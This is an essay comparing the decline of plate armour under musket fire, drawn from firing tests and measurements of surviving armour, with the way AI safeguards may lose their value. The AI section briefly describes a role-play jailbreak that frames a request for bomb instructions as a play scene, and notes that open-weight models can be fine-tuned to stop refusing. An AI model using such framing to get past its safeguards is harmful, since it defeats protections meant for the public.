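# The musket, the decline of plate armour, and how fast AI safeguards lose their value

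## Plate armour, firearms and AI safeguards

Plate armour is made of shaped steel or iron plates, jointed so that the wearer can move. By about 1420 to 1430, European armourers had developed the full suit, which covered a man from head to foot. As firearms spread during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, soldiers gave up one piece after another, and by about 1700 those who still wore plate usually had little more than a breastplate and backplate. The popular explanation is that the musket could shoot through steel and so made armour useless.

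The musket reduced plate armour to the breastplate within about a century, and by analogy the measures that now keep AI systems from doing harm may lose their value as more capable models arrive. This forecast is only as reliable as the history behind it, which is less tidy than the popular version. Good armour could still stop bullets while soldiers were giving it up, and its decline took from under a century to nearly four centuries, depending on the starting date.

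### The armour and the guns

A full suit of plate armour was less clumsy than its reputation suggests. A suit made for battle usually weighed 20 to 25 kg, including a helmet of 2 to 4 kg, according to Dirk Breiding in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Arms and Armor*. Movable rivets and leather straps joined the plates and narrow metal strips on each limb, and a good fit spread the load over the whole body. In modern trials with original suits and accurate copies, even untrained men could mount a horse, lie down, get up again and run. The best suits were luxuries. In November 1546 the future emperor Ferdinand I ordered a horse armour and a large garniture, a suit with interchangeable pieces for different kinds of fighting. The work took his court armourer a year, and the garniture cost more than 1,200 gold coins, twelve times the annual salary of a senior court official.

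Most soldiers wore no such armour. Pikemen, who fought in close ranks with spears 14 to 18 feet long, needed both hands for the weapon and had little room to dodge, so they wanted a helmet and some cover for the body. Armourers made them munition armour, which was cheap, simplified and produced in bulk. Governments increasingly bought and issued it. The Worcester Art Museum's *Battle Ready* (2021) includes an English pikeman's half-armour from about 1625 to 1645 that weighs 14 lb 8 oz (6.6 kg).

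The earliest handheld guns were short metal tubes on a wooden stock or staff. The gunner held the weapon with one hand and used the other to touch a burning cord to a small hole in the barrel. The arquebus, a shoulder-fired gun of the later fifteenth century, had a proper stock and a matchlock, a mechanism that lowered the burning cord into the powder when the gunner pulled a trigger. According to the magazine Military History Matters, a foot soldier could deliver effective fire with it at up to 150 yards. The musket, a heavier version, needed a forked rest under the barrel and took longer to load, but it was effective at up to 300 yards. These ranges are for volleys into a mass of men, since neither gun could reliably hit a chosen individual. A drill book of 1606 divided loading into 42 movements, and one shot a minute was a good rate.

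Balagan's *Firearms of the Thirty Years War*, a hobbyist's compilation, describes a typical sixteenth-century musket as six feet long and 7.3 to 9.1 kg, with a two-ounce ball. In the sixteenth century "musket" meant this heavy gun, which is the one in the popular story. Later writers used the word for almost any infantry long gun, including much lighter ones.

Horsemen needed another way to fire a gun, because a lit cord was awkward to manage from the saddle. The wheellock, available in pistols from about 1520, used a spring-driven steel wheel that spun against pyrite and threw sparks into the powder. A rider could carry several loaded pistols in holsters and draw each when he wanted it. Many of the men who took to these pistols wore armour, so armour and firearms were used together from early on. When the emperor Charles V fought at Mühlberg in 1547, he had a wheellock on his saddle, and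 his armourer had covered every finger of his right gauntlet with plate except the trigger finger, which had flexible mail.

Armourers responded to guns by making plates thicker, and they shot at a piece before selling or issuing it to show buyers that it worked. This test was called the proof, and armour that passed was "of proof". The breastplate and backplate of the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Cuirassier's Armor*, dated 1621, both went through this test, and the maker then hammered the dents almost flat and worked what remained into the decoration. Other makers left the dent for the customer to see.

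### From the first handguns to about 1700

Europe had guns before it had the full suit of plate armour. Douglas Peifer's *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* dates the earliest European uses of gunpowder weapons to 1327, by the English against the Scots, and 1331, at the siege of Cividale in northern Italy. Handheld guns were in service by the late fourteenth century. Armourers completed the full suit about a generation later, so it was only ever worn in armies that already had firearms.

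For a long time guns did little to displace plate armour. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, armoured horsemen still made up between half and two-thirds of his army, by Peifer's figures. The Worcester Art Museum judges Cerignola, in 1503, to be the first battle decided by infantry with firearms. At Pavia in 1525, pikemen and arquebusiers, supported by cavalry and artillery, beat the heavy cavalry of Francis I. Such victories were exceptions until the second half of the century, when guns were common and infantry normally decided battles. Peifer reckons that by about 1550 foot soldiers outnumbered horsemen six to one in the French field army. The museum puts the cavalry's share of French and Spanish armies higher, at 20 to 30 per cent, and adds that cavalry still decided many battles.

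Dates for the musket's arrival differ by about forty years. At the siege of Parma in 1521, many Spanish soldiers reportedly carried an "arquebus with rest", which fits the later description of a musket. Balagan, citing a 1975 work by Gush, dates the Spanish introduction of the musket to the 1540s, and Military History Matters dates it from the 1560s. These dates may mark stages of one process, in which a heavy gun that some men took to a siege became a standard weapon. Much of Europe had the musket by the 1570s.

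Armour shrank from the ends of the limbs inward. According to the Denver Art Museum's *The Changing Nature of Warfare*, by the late 1500s foot soldiers were concentrating their armour on the head and torso, while horsemen still wore far more but had begun to go without plate below the knee. By around 1600 French heavy cavalry had replaced the lance with a pair of pistols. The suits that survive from those years are heavy, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Armor for Heavy Cavalry*, for example, weighs 34.98 kg. The typical wearer was now the cuirassier, a horseman who carried pistols and a sword and wore plate down to the tops of his riding boots.

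Cuirassiers wore this harness across Europe from about 1600 to 1640. It fell out of use shortly after 1650, according to the Cleveland Museum of Art's entry for *Armor for a Cavalry Soldier (Cuirassier)*. By the end of the century soldiers had largely abandoned armour, although French cavalry sometimes still wore a cuirass (a breastplate and backplate). The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Shot-Proof Cuirass (Breastplate and Backplate)* is a late example, made for a high-ranking officer. Helmets were rare on European battlefields after about 1700, though Polish hussars still wore a good deal of plate into the eighteenth century.

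### Counting the years

How long plate armour took to decline depends on which events mark the start and end. The table gives rounded intervals to two possible end points, the disappearance of the cuirassier's near-full armour and the situation around 1700, when little beyond the cuirass remained.

| Starting point | Years to about 1650 | Years to about 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| First gunpowder weapons in Europe, 1327 | 320 | 370 |
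| Full suit complete, about 1425 | 225 | 275 |
| Infantry firearms decide a battle, 1503 | 150 | 200 |
| Heavy arquebus with a rest, 1521 | 130 | 180 |
| Spanish musket, on the 1540s date | 105 | 155 |
| Spanish musket, on the 1560s date | 85 | 135 |

The popular story's "about a century" is therefore defensible if the count uses one of the later dates for the musket and the earlier end point. But counting from the 1540s attributes all of the later decline to the musket, when massed infantry had already been gaining on armoured horsemen for decades before armies adopted it.

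The longest count is more than 300 years, which is how long Breiding of the Metropolitan Museum of Art observes that firearms and plate armour coexisted. Historians often say much the same of firearms and armoured knights. This is true, and it shows that gunpowder did not quickly make the knight obsolete. But for the first century of that period, guns were crude and the full suit of plate did not yet exist. Breiding attributes the decline of armour to the growing efficiency of firearms rather than their mere presence. On that view, the count should start when guns became good enough and common enough to matter, which is harder to date than an invention.

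He also dates the gradual decline of armour to no earlier than the second half of the seventeenth century, while the Denver Art Museum says soldiers were discarding parts of it before 1600. The two dates measure different things, since a horseman of 1600 who had left off his lower-leg plates was still recognisably a man in armour. The loss was also uneven. Armour changed slowly for two centuries, and then the cavalry gave up a whole type of harness within ten or twenty years of its ordinary use, a sudden change that an average rate over the full period would hide.

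### Three measures of a defence

The word "decline" can describe at least three different changes: a fall in a defence's stopping power, in its net value or in its use. Stopping power is whether the defence blocks the attack. Net value is whether it is worth its cost and burden to the person who pays for it and carries it. Use is how many people still rely on it. With armour, the three often did not fall together, although one might expect them to, with stopping power falling first.

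A firing range can settle only the question of stopping power. Staff of the provincial armoury in Graz, Austria, fired genuine early guns to test it in 1988 and 1989, as Krenn, Kalaus and Hall report in *Material Culture and Military History*. Stopping power always has to be stated for a particular attack. A pikeman's munition breastplate gave little protection from a musket ball but a great deal from a pike or a sword, and English pikemen were still wearing such armour in the 1640s. They also faced pikes, so their armour looks obsolete only if the musket is the only attack considered.

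Armourers maintained the stopping power of expensive suits by making them heavier, which reduced their net value. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Cuirassier Armor*, of a type common between about 1600 and 1640, has extra plates with proof dents and weighs more than 86 pounds, or 39 kg. A soldier can wear at most about 35 kg of armour and still fight effectively, a limit that can be called the weight ceiling. A suit like this one could stop shots as its maker promised and still not be worth wearing for a man who had to ride and fight in it all day.

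The net value of armour also depended on the job. Soldiers who dug trenches and worked under fire at sieges did not have to march or ride far in their armour, so they kept very heavy pieces after field armies had given them up. One siege breastplate described by the Denver Art Museum weighs 24 lb 10 oz (11.2 kg) and has several bullet marks, so it may have saved its owner more than once. On a long march it would have been a liability. The steel was still as strong as before when soldiers stopped using it. Old armour sat in royal stores, and in the 1700s someone decorated a pikeman's body armour and a cavalryman's helmet, probably from the British royal armouries, apparently for a ceremony.

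### The terms on the AI side

A safeguard here is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system. One example is training a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. Another is limiting access, as when a company allows only vetted security researchers to use its strongest hacking model.

A capability jump is the arrival of models that can do a kind of task earlier models could not. For example, one generation of models might be able to explain a software flaw that a person has already found, while the next can find an unknown flaw and write a working attack, even if the two generations sound much alike in conversation. A capability jump is the nearest counterpart to the heavy musket, and it is similarly hard to date, because a model may show an ability in a laboratory well before many people can use it cheaply.

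A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. For example, a user who cannot get bomb instructions by asking directly might ask for a scene in a play in which a chemist explains the steps to an apprentice. Developers often defend against jailbreaks by adding a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. If the chatbot wrote the scene, the classifier would stop it before it reached the user.

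These layers depend on the developer's control of the system. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without a classifier, and can train it further on examples of compliance until it no longer refuses. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

The three measures apply fairly well to AI safeguards. A classifier's stopping power is the share of harmful requests it blocks from a stated kind of attacker. Its net value also accounts for the cost of computing, the delay, and the harmless questions it blocks, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Its use is the number of developers who run it and the share of traffic that passes through it. A classifier could decline on any one of these measures without declining on the others, so anyone forecasting that safeguards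 will "lose their value" has to specify which measure they mean.

Replacement time, or how long it takes to design a new defence and put it into general use, also matters for speed. From the 1550s, the best armourers of Germany, Italy and England fitted their garnitures with removable reinforcing breastplates against gunfire. This was some thirty years after the heavy arquebus appeared at Parma, and ordinary soldiers never received anything so good. For AI, the comparable interval would run from the first working example of a new jailbreak to when most of the systems people use can resist it.

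## Firing tests of early guns against steel

Until the late 1980s, historians had mostly anecdotal evidence of what early guns could do to steel plate. Accurate ballistic tests need instruments that did not exist before the middle of the nineteenth century, and by then researchers were more interested in newer weapons. One of the few exceptions was Benjamin Robins, who in 1742 fired muskets at a ballistic pendulum, a hanging block whose swing shows how fast the ball was moving, and calculated an average speed of 509 metres a second. The fullest measurements come from the provincial armoury in Graz, where staff could choose from more than 7,800 muskets and pistols.

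### The Graz tests

The armoury picked sixteen guns dating from 1571 to after 1750, most of them ordinary issue weapons rather than a gunsmith's best work. Krenn and colleagues report that two were too weak to fire safely, and that the team fired 325 shots from the other fourteen on an Austrian army range. Technicians clamped each gun in a modern frame and set off the charge electrically, which ruled out shaky aim and faulty locks. They used modern black powder weighing about a third as much as the ball, and adjusted the charge until each gun performed at its best. Instruments measured the ball's speed at about 8 and 24 metres, and the team calculated the muzzle speed from those readings.

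The average muzzle velocity was 454 metres a second, well above the speed of sound, and most of the guns were within 50 metres a second of the average. The investigators found no significant ballistic improvement over nearly two centuries of gunmaking, which counts against the idea that guns grew steadily stronger until plate armour failed.

However, tests with modern powder may hide the effect of historical improvements in powder. Alan Williams, a specialist in the metallurgy of armour, estimates that a late sixteenth-century musket delivered about 2,300 joules (J) of energy with a loose powder mixture and about 3,000 J with powder formed into grains. Better powder could therefore add about 30 per cent to the energy without any change in the gun.

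To test accuracy, the team shot at paper targets 100 metres away and counted hits on an area of 167 by 30 cm, roughly the front of a standing man. Six of the ten long guns with usable results scattered their shots so widely that a hit was effectively luck. The only one that did clearly better had a rifled barrel, with spiral grooves to spin the ball, but two other rifled muskets did badly. A ball fired from a smooth barrel picks up an uncontrolled spin and curves in flight like a sliced golf ball, and even perfect workmanship could not have prevented this.

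Armies compensated for the guns' inaccuracy by firing at massed troops. In eighteenth-century trials against a target 30 metres long and just over 2 metres high, representing a battalion, about 60 per cent of shots hit at 75 metres and 20 per cent at 300. The historian Bert Hall, who wrote the second half of the Graz article, suspects even these figures are optimistic.

### How quickly a ball lost its energy

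The Graz balls slowed quickly because a sphere is a poor shape for flight. Over the first 24 metres, they lost about 2.5 metres per second for every metre travelled, roughly three times the loss of a modern bullet. The article's abstract overstates this as a loss of "most" of the kinetic energy within 30 to 50 metres.

A musket ball loses about half its kinetic energy by 50 metres. Energy depends on the square of speed, so a ball that leaves the muzzle at 454 metres a second and slows at the measured rate has 70 per cent of its energy left after 30 metres, when its speed is 379 metres a second, and 53 per cent after 50 metres, when its speed is 329. The true figures at 50 metres are probably a little higher, because air resistance weakens as the ball slows. The loss was similar for one of the pistols, whose energy per square centimetre fell 34 per cent, from 838 J at the muzzle to 550 J at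 30 metres. A slightly larger loss is expected there, because a light pistol ball slows faster than a heavy musket ball.

That is still a large loss for anyone relying on a gun to pierce steel, and it also makes wounds smaller. The team fired into blocks of soap, which keep the shape of the hole. One flintlock musket left a cavity of 369 cm³ at 9 metres and only 155 cm³ at 100 metres.

### A pistol shot at an Augsburg plate

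The most informative shot of the series came from a wheellock pistol made in Nuremberg around 1620. The team fired it from 8.5 metres at a piece of horse armour made in Augsburg between 1570 and 1580. The plate was 2.8 to 3.0 mm of mild steel, hardened by cold hammering. The team placed a sandbag covered with two layers of linen behind the plate to represent a clothed man.

The ball weighed 9.54 g and struck at 436 metres a second, with an energy of 907 J. It went through the steel and stopped in the linen without entering the sandbag. It lost about a quarter of its weight, and the plate threw off no splinters. The experimenters judged that a man wearing the armour would have escaped with bruises on his chest, even though the ball had pierced the plate.

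A harder test used the flintlock musket at 9 metres against 3 mm of modern steel backed by linen and a soap block. This time the ball entered the soap, and splinters went about 8 cm deep. But the cavity was only 25 cm³, about the size one of the pistols made in bare soap, compared with 369 cm³ for the musket without the plate.

Krenn and colleagues attribute the Augsburg plate's better result to the skill of its maker. They may be right, but these two shots are weak evidence, because the musket ball that struck the modern plate was nearly three times as heavy as the pistol ball that struck the Augsburg plate.

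### Bows, crossbows and guns compared

Arrows and crossbow bolts struck with between 80 and 200 J of energy, according to the history blog *Collections*, which draws heavily on Williams's book *The Knight and the Blast Furnace* (2003). In the Graz series, an arquebus produced 1,752 J at the muzzle and a musket 3,125 J. That musket was modest by sixteenth-century standards, with a ball of about 30 g. A heavy musket from 1571 produced 4,444 J, and another from the 1580s produced nearly 7,000 J.

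These figures exaggerate the gun's advantage against steel, because an arrow concentrates its energy on a point, while a lead ball has to force a hole as wide as itself and flattens as it does so. *Weapons versus plate armour* (Nieminen, 2012) reproduces, for readers of an enthusiasts' forum, Williams's figures for the energy needed to pierce mild steel with a square hit.

| Thickness of plate | Arrow | Bullet |
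|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 55 J | 450 J |
| 2 mm | 175 J | 750 J |
| 3 mm | 300 J | 1,700 J |
| 4 mm | 475 J | 3,400 J |

On these figures, a 200 J bolt from a very strong crossbow pierces slightly more than 2 mm of steel, and a 3,125 J musket ball slightly less than 4 mm. The ball has nearly sixteen times the energy but pierces less than twice the thickness. Even so, the difference mattered, because a 2 mm breastplate stopped nearly every arrow but not a musket ball at close range. Armourers could still hope to stop the ball by adding a few millimetres of steel.

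### The Chicago test

A team led by Jonathan Tavares, a curator at the Art Institute of Chicago, tried to find out whether the best armourers had closed the gap. The NOVA television documentary *Secrets of the Shining Knight* (2017) followed the work. The team copied part of an armour that the English royal workshop at Greenwich had made around 1588, probably for a courtier named Lord Compton, when England expected a Spanish army with plenty of muskets. The armour included a reinforcing breastplate to wear over the main one.

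The metalsmith Ric Furrer smelted the steel from ore with charcoal and hammered it into plates. His first attempt at a breastplate failed after 200 hours of work. The armourer Jeff Wasson then shaped the two pieces. He copied the taper of the original, which was about a sixteenth of an inch thick at the edge and a quarter of an inch (roughly 6 mm) at the centre. He heated the finished pieces, cooled them suddenly in oil and warmed them again, which makes steel hard without leaving it too brittle.

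A ballistics company in Maryland fired the musket. The first target was a breastplate of modern steel a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm) thick, which stood in for munition armour, the kind common soldiers wore. It was as thick as the originals and made of better metal, but the ball went straight through it. This was the likely result on Williams's figures, since a ball can pierce a plate that thin with well under 1,000 J of energy.

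The Greenwich copy stopped the ball, which broke up on the outer plate and left a dent slightly larger than a thumb. Williams, interviewed for the film, had been less hopeful about anyone shot by a musketeer at short range, saying "nothing is going to help you."

This is good evidence that a sixteenth-century workshop could make armour that stopped a musket ball, but much weaker evidence about which features stopped it. The Greenwich copy was thicker, harder and more sharply curved than the first target, and was backed by a second plate with an air gap between. The team changed all of this at once and, in the film, fired one shot at each target. The narrator credits hardening with making good armour bulletproof, but thickness alone might have been enough.

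### What extra thickness buys

The energy needed to pierce a plate rises faster than its thickness. It is usually taken to grow as thickness to the power 1.6, a rule that *How Much Does the Protection of Low-Tech Armour Vary?* (2017) takes from a study by Blyth and Atkins. Williams applies the same rule to armour. A plate twice as thick takes about three times the energy to pierce, and one three times as thick takes nearly six times.

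In the Graz pistol test, a plate about 2.9 mm thick just used up the ball's 907 J. The musket ball's 3,125 J is 3.4 times as much. By the rule that the energy needed rises with thickness to the power 1.6, the plate would have to be 3.4^(1/1.6), or about 2.2, times as thick, which is roughly 6.3 mm. Weight rises in proportion to thickness, so a 3 kg breastplate would become one of about 6.5 kg.

Thickening the plate favoured the armourer, because plate only 2.2 times as heavy could withstand 3.4 times the energy. But the wearer had to carry the extra weight, and doubling the weight of a full suit throughout would have exceeded the weight ceiling.

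This estimate is probably too high, because it ignores the size of the ball. A 30 g lead musket ball is about 17 mm across and the pistol ball was about 12 mm, so the musket ball spread its energy over a little more than twice the area. It had only 1.6 times the pistol ball's energy per square centimetre. If energy per unit area is what matters, the same rule gives 3.9 mm of steel, close to the figure from Williams's table. The table below gives both estimates for the Graz guns, using the energy at impact for the pistol and at the muzzle for the other guns.

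| Gun | Energy | Plate needed, from energy alone | Plate needed, allowing for ball size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | 907 J | 2.9 mm | 2.9 mm |
| Arquebus | 1,752 J | 4.4 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Musket | 3,125 J | 6.3 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Heavy musket, 1571 | 4,444 J | 7.8 mm | 4.4 mm |
| Heavy musket, 1580s | about 7,000 J | 10.4 mm | 5.2 mm |

Many surviving shot-proof breastplates are 4 to 6 mm thick, which fits the last column better. By 50 metres, a ball from the 3,125 J musket would have lost about half its energy, so about 4.2 mm of plate would stop it even on the more demanding estimate. "Musket-proof" therefore meant little unless the seller said which musket and what distance.

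The rule is less certain than its precise exponent suggests. Blyth and Atkins studied the stabbing of sheet metal with a triangular knife, not gunfire, and the exponent may be nearer 2, which would lower the 6.3 mm figure to 5.4 mm. According to the naval-weapons site NavWeaps, plates much thinner than the projectile's diameter, plates of intermediate thickness and very thick plates all behave differently. A single exponent is therefore unlikely to hold for all thicknesses. Williams's bullet figures support this, since the required energy less than doubles from 1 to 2 mm but increases by a factor of 4.5 from 2 to 4 mm.

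The type of metal matters about as much as its thickness. According to multipliers that Nieminen takes from Williams, the iron used in munition armour takes half as much energy to pierce as mild steel, and hardened steel takes one and a half times as much. By the thickness rule, a munition plate would have to be twice as thick as a hardened one to stop the same ball. Nieminen estimates that stopping a musket ball at short range takes 8 to 9 mm of iron. The evidence for the multipliers is limited. Few researchers are willing to shoot at original armour, and those who do usually test only a handful of cheap pieces, so nobody has properly compared the historical grades of metal.

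### One thick plate or two thin ones

Under this rule, a 4 mm plate should take about one and a half times as much energy to pierce as two separate 2 mm plates of the same total weight. Tobias Capwell, a curator of arms and armour who also appears in the NOVA film, holds the opposite view, that several layers protect better than one layer of the same total thickness.

Some armourers evidently agreed with him. Garth Vincent's *A duplex breastplate, 17th century*, a dealer's description, explains that the maker forged two fairly thin sheets of wrought iron into close contact but kept them separate, hoping to stop shot without adding much weight.

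Williams's figures support Capwell for very thin plates but contradict him for thick ones. Piercing two 1 mm plates would take 900 J in total, and piercing a single 2 mm plate only 750 J. But piercing two 2 mm plates would take 1,500 J, and piercing a single 4 mm plate 3,400 J. So at the thicknesses that stopped muskets, the single plate should resist better if the metal is equally good.

A single thick plate may not have protected as well as two thinner ones. Early iron and steel contained slag, the glassy waste left over from smelting, and a weak spot in one sheet would seldom lie directly over a weak spot in the other. The Chicago test cannot settle this, because the outer plate stopped the ball by itself. The owner could also take a reinforcing plate off, which was a clearer advantage.

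### From the range to the battlefield

Nearly everything on a test range favours the gun. The ball strikes squarely, the target stays still, and the powder charge is the best the team could find. In battle, many shots struck at an angle, and good armour was curved to cause this. *Collections* estimates that a strike at 45 degrees may need a third more energy to penetrate. In a reply to a reader, its author adds that such tests establish where penetration is possible, not where it is likely.

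Where the ball hits also matters. Jones and Birch, in *Low Velocity Perforation Design Of Metal Plates*, found that clamped mild steel plates resist better at the centre than near their supports, and that a round-nosed striker needs more energy to perforate them than a flat one. Their strikers moved at no more than about 13 metres a second, so the figures do not apply to musket balls, which also flatten on impact.

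The position of the hit matters even more with real armour, since thickness can vary two- or threefold within a single piece. By the 1.6 rule, piercing the thickest part would then take three to six times as much energy as piercing the thinnest. A ball might bounce off the middle of a breastplate, while another from the same gun might go through near the armpit.

Soldiers also sometimes loaded several balls at once, which the Graz team did not test. In July 1609 the French explorer Samuel de Champlain loaded his arquebus with four balls, walked to within 30 yards of a Mohawk war band and aimed at one of three chiefs. His single shot killed two of the chiefs and wounded another man. Loading several balls would have changed both the chance of a hit and the energy of each ball.

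Firing tests also cannot measure how men behaved under fire, including how repeated volleys affected those who survived them. Hall suggests that soldiers learned to stand in ranks and face muskets partly because the guns were so inaccurate that each man could believe the odds favoured him. This is plausible but speculative. The same uncertainty applies to armour, because a man may have decided whether to wear a breastplate based on what he had seen happen to the men around him.

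### The pistol and the musket

Hall draws a bolder conclusion from the tests, arguing that early muskets were too inaccurate, and lost power too quickly, to drive armoured cavalry from the field, and that historians should give more of the credit to the pistol. The two Graz pistols hit the man-sized target 85 and 99 per cent of the time, and their shots fell within an area 10 to 15 per cent as large as the average for the long guns.

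The pistols' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the team tested them at 30 metres and the long guns at 100. If shots spread out in straight lines, the area they cover grows with the square of the distance, so a musket's pattern at 30 metres would be about 9 per cent of its size at 100 metres. By that estimate, the pistols were no more accurate than the muskets. They also hit with much less energy, but a rider could carry a pistol to close range before firing.

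The Augsburg test is evidence against Hall's view, even at close range. A pistol ball fired from 8.5 metres spent all its energy on 2.9 mm of good steel and would have left the wearer bruised. Hall accepts that pistol wounds might not kill. His case is stronger for the rest of the body, where the plates were thinner. By the thickness rule, a 1.5 mm plate on an arm or thigh would absorb only about 320 J of the ball's 907 J, leaving more than enough to break a bone. The rider's horse was also a large target.

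Armourers seem to have expected danger in the same places. According to the Worcester Art Museum's *Articulated shotproof breastplate*, makers often built breastplates and helmets to resist muskets, but generally made the pieces for the arms, legs and back lighter and tested them only against pistols. A customer who paid for pistol-proof armour on his arms plainly took pistols seriously, but if the armour had passed its test honestly, it also protected him from them.

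Hall quotes the historian Claude Gaier, who wrote that mounted pistoleers, not infantry, ended the long dominance of heavy cavalry armed with the lance. The cuirassiers who replaced the lancers still wore plate. The Graz results are compatible with the pistol having driven out the lance, but they give little reason to think that it drove out the breastplate, since one thin enough to wear comfortably could stop a pistol ball. Horsemen wore heavier armour because of the musket.

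## What surviving armour shows about thickness, weight and metal

Surviving pieces show that the musket made some armour much heavier. Williams found that the thickest breastplates of the fifteenth century were around 2 mm thick. By the late sixteenth century, plates of around 6 mm are common among surviving pieces. But many customers never bought the thicker kind. From the mid-fifteenth to the mid-seventeenth century, armourers went on making ordinary breastplates of 1.5 to 3 mm, which a man could wear in reasonable comfort.

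Williams also reports that suits of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries seldom weighed more than 15 kg, and that the figure had risen to 25 kg by the late sixteenth. This rise is less certain, because Breiding gives 20 to 25 kg as the usual range for a battle suit, well above Williams's early figure. A suit that Valentin Siebenbürger of Nuremberg made in the 1530s, before the musket was a standard weapon, already weighs 23.75 kg.

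That suit is in the National Museum of Slovenia. In *Thickness Mapping of Body Armour*, Lazar and Kraner (2019) used long-jawed calipers to take more than fifty readings on each of eight breastplates, including this suit's. The table leaves out the rims, which armourers rolled or reinforced.

| Breastplate | Date | Weight | Thinnest to thickest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siebenbürger, for a heavy cavalryman | 1530s | 3.5 kg | 0.9–3.5 mm |
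| Infantry munition armour | about 1550 | 2.7 kg | 0.8–2.2 mm |
| Munition armour, probably Nuremberg | 1560–1575 | 1.9 kg | 0.6–3.9 mm |
| Infantry munition armour, Nuremberg | about 1580 | 1.8 kg | 0.6–2.1 mm |
| Hussar officer's | 1580–1590 | 2.5 kg | 0.4–3.2 mm |
| Heavy munition armour | about 1600 | 5.7 kg | 1.5–7.8 mm |
| Two Austrian cuirassiers' | about 1850 | 4.6 and 4.9 kg | 1.1–5.9 mm |

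Eight pieces are too few to establish a trend, but they fit Williams's pattern. The infantry plate of about 1580 is no thicker than the one from a generation earlier, although much of Europe had the musket by then. Every piece is thickest near the middle and thins towards the edges, usually by a factor of four to six. By the 1.6 rule, piercing the heavy plate of about 1600 would take about fourteen times as much energy at its thickest point as at its thinnest. A single quoted thickness usually describes only the best-protected part of the chest.

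### Thick iron instead of better steel

Armourers could also stop bullets by using better metal. Williams examined the metal of some 600 armours for *The Knight and the Blast Furnace* and found that iron became more common in the mass-produced armour of the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Makers relied on thickness for protection instead, especially after about 1575. Williams blames this response, as well as the gun itself, for the end of the full suit, because the added thickness eventually made armour intolerable to wear.

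Iron was a worse material for armour than steel, mainly because of slag. Williams explains in *The manufacture of armour in Medieval Europe* that early furnaces heated ore with charcoal but never melted the iron, so the slag stayed in the lump. When a smith hammered the lump into a plate, the slag left it brittle in the direction from which a blow would come. Under different furnace conditions, the iron absorbed more carbon and became steel. Some of the carbon also reacted with iron oxide in the slag and turned the oxide into metal, so the steel was cleaner as well as harder. An armourer could then harden the steel further by cooling it suddenly, which is called quenching.

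The Vickers scale rates a metal's hardness by the dent a diamond point leaves under a known load. *A Technical Note on the Armour and Equipment for Jousting* (Williams, Edge and colleagues, 2012) gives values of 100 to 120 for iron, 180 to 260 for steel and 300 to 700 for the material formed by quenching steel. Reheating made quenched steel less brittle but also removed some of this hardness.

If 3.9 mm of mild steel could just stop a ball, Williams's multipliers imply that stopping it would take about 6 mm of munition iron or about 3 mm of hardened steel, which would weigh half as much as the iron.

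One of Williams's own measurements fits this estimate badly. In his tests, a lead bullet needed 900 J to defeat 1.9 mm of wrought iron, more than the 750 J he gives for 2 mm of mild steel. Williams simulated blows in a laboratory rig and, according to *Collections*, counted armour as defeated only if the penetration reached 40 mm. The iron was "Swedish" sheet, which may have contained less slag than most munition armour. The claim that munition iron had half the strength of mild steel therefore seems to rest largely on an allowance for slag, and the saving from hardened steel may have been smaller.

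Armourers knew that better metal could replace thickness. Williams and colleagues found that armour for jousting with sharp lances was sometimes thinner than armour for the safer joust with blunted ones, but the thinner pieces were made of better metal. Most of the jousting pieces in an earlier group of samples were iron or low-carbon steel, probably because a jouster wore his armour only briefly, so extra thickness was the simplest protection. One suit for the blunted joust weighs 40.9 kg, including a helm of nearly 9 kg. Makers of munition armour also used extra thickness instead of better metal, although soldiers had to march in it.

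Hardening was also difficult to do well because a thick plate cools unevenly and may crack. This may be one reason some makers turned to duplex breastplates, which were made from two sheets. Garth Vincent explains that in some of these the smith folded the edges of the outer sheet over the inner one, and in others he riveted or hammer-welded the two together.

Gilding could make hard armour even more difficult to produce, because it required heat. Williams (1998) reheated two specimens of sixteenth-century armour and found that they softened faster than expected from modern steels. A customer who wanted a gilded breastplate might therefore have had to accept a softer one.

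All these findings depend on tiny samples, usually from an inside edge. De Re Militari's review of *The Knight and the Blast Furnace* objects that Williams sometimes judges a whole armour from one such spot, when hardness can vary widely across a single breastplate. In the jousting study, the surface hardness of one helm ranges from 210 to 490 on the Vickers scale, or from ordinary steel to well-hardened steel. Williams answers that where he could sample several pieces of one armour, their metal and treatment were broadly alike. The finding of a general shift towards iron is probably reliable, since it rests on many pieces, but the grade assigned to any one breastplate is less reliable.

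### The weight ceiling

Better steel would have delayed the problem of weight but not solved it. The weight limit of about 35 kg applies however fit and well trained the soldier is. Siebenbürger's suit weighed 23.75 kg, which left its wearer about 11 kg for protection from bullets.

The breastplate of that suit weighs 3.5 kg and the backplate 1.9 kg. If the helmet weighed about 3 kg, a guess based on the usual range, the arms, legs and other parts weighed about 15 kg. Lazar and Kraner give a thickness of 1 to 1.5 mm for the plates other than the breastplate and helmet. The table shows how the weight changes if an armourer thickens the breastplate to 6 mm and then thickens the thin plates from 1.25 mm to the values estimated from the Graz tests.

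| Version of the suit | Breastplate | Limbs and other thin plates | Whole suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As made | 3.5 kg | 15 kg | 24 kg |
| Chest at 6 mm | 6 kg | 15 kg | 26 kg |
| Chest at 6 mm, limbs at 2.9 mm to stop a pistol ball | 6 kg | 36 kg | 47 kg |
| Chest at 6 mm, limbs at 3.9 mm to stop a musket ball | 6 kg | 48 kg | 59 kg |

Protecting the chest adds only 2.5 kg, because the breastplate covers a small part of the body and was already the thickest piece. The limbs have far more surface, and their armour was only about a third as thick as it needed to be. Even making the limb armour pistol-proof takes the suit well over the weight ceiling.

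The calculation is crude, but real armour gives similar results. The heavy breastplate of about 1600 is more than twice as thick at its centre as Siebenbürger's but only 2.2 kg heavier. At the heavy extreme, an armour of the Duc de Guise weighs 42 kg. Its breastplate has three bullet marks, but no bullet went through.

Because of this arithmetic, makers usually kept their strongest metal for the breastplate and helmet. A French order of 1569 for 612 cuirasses specified fronts that would resist an arquebus and backs that needed to resist only a pistol. A century later, the French writer Gaya still recommended a similar division.

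### Which pieces went first

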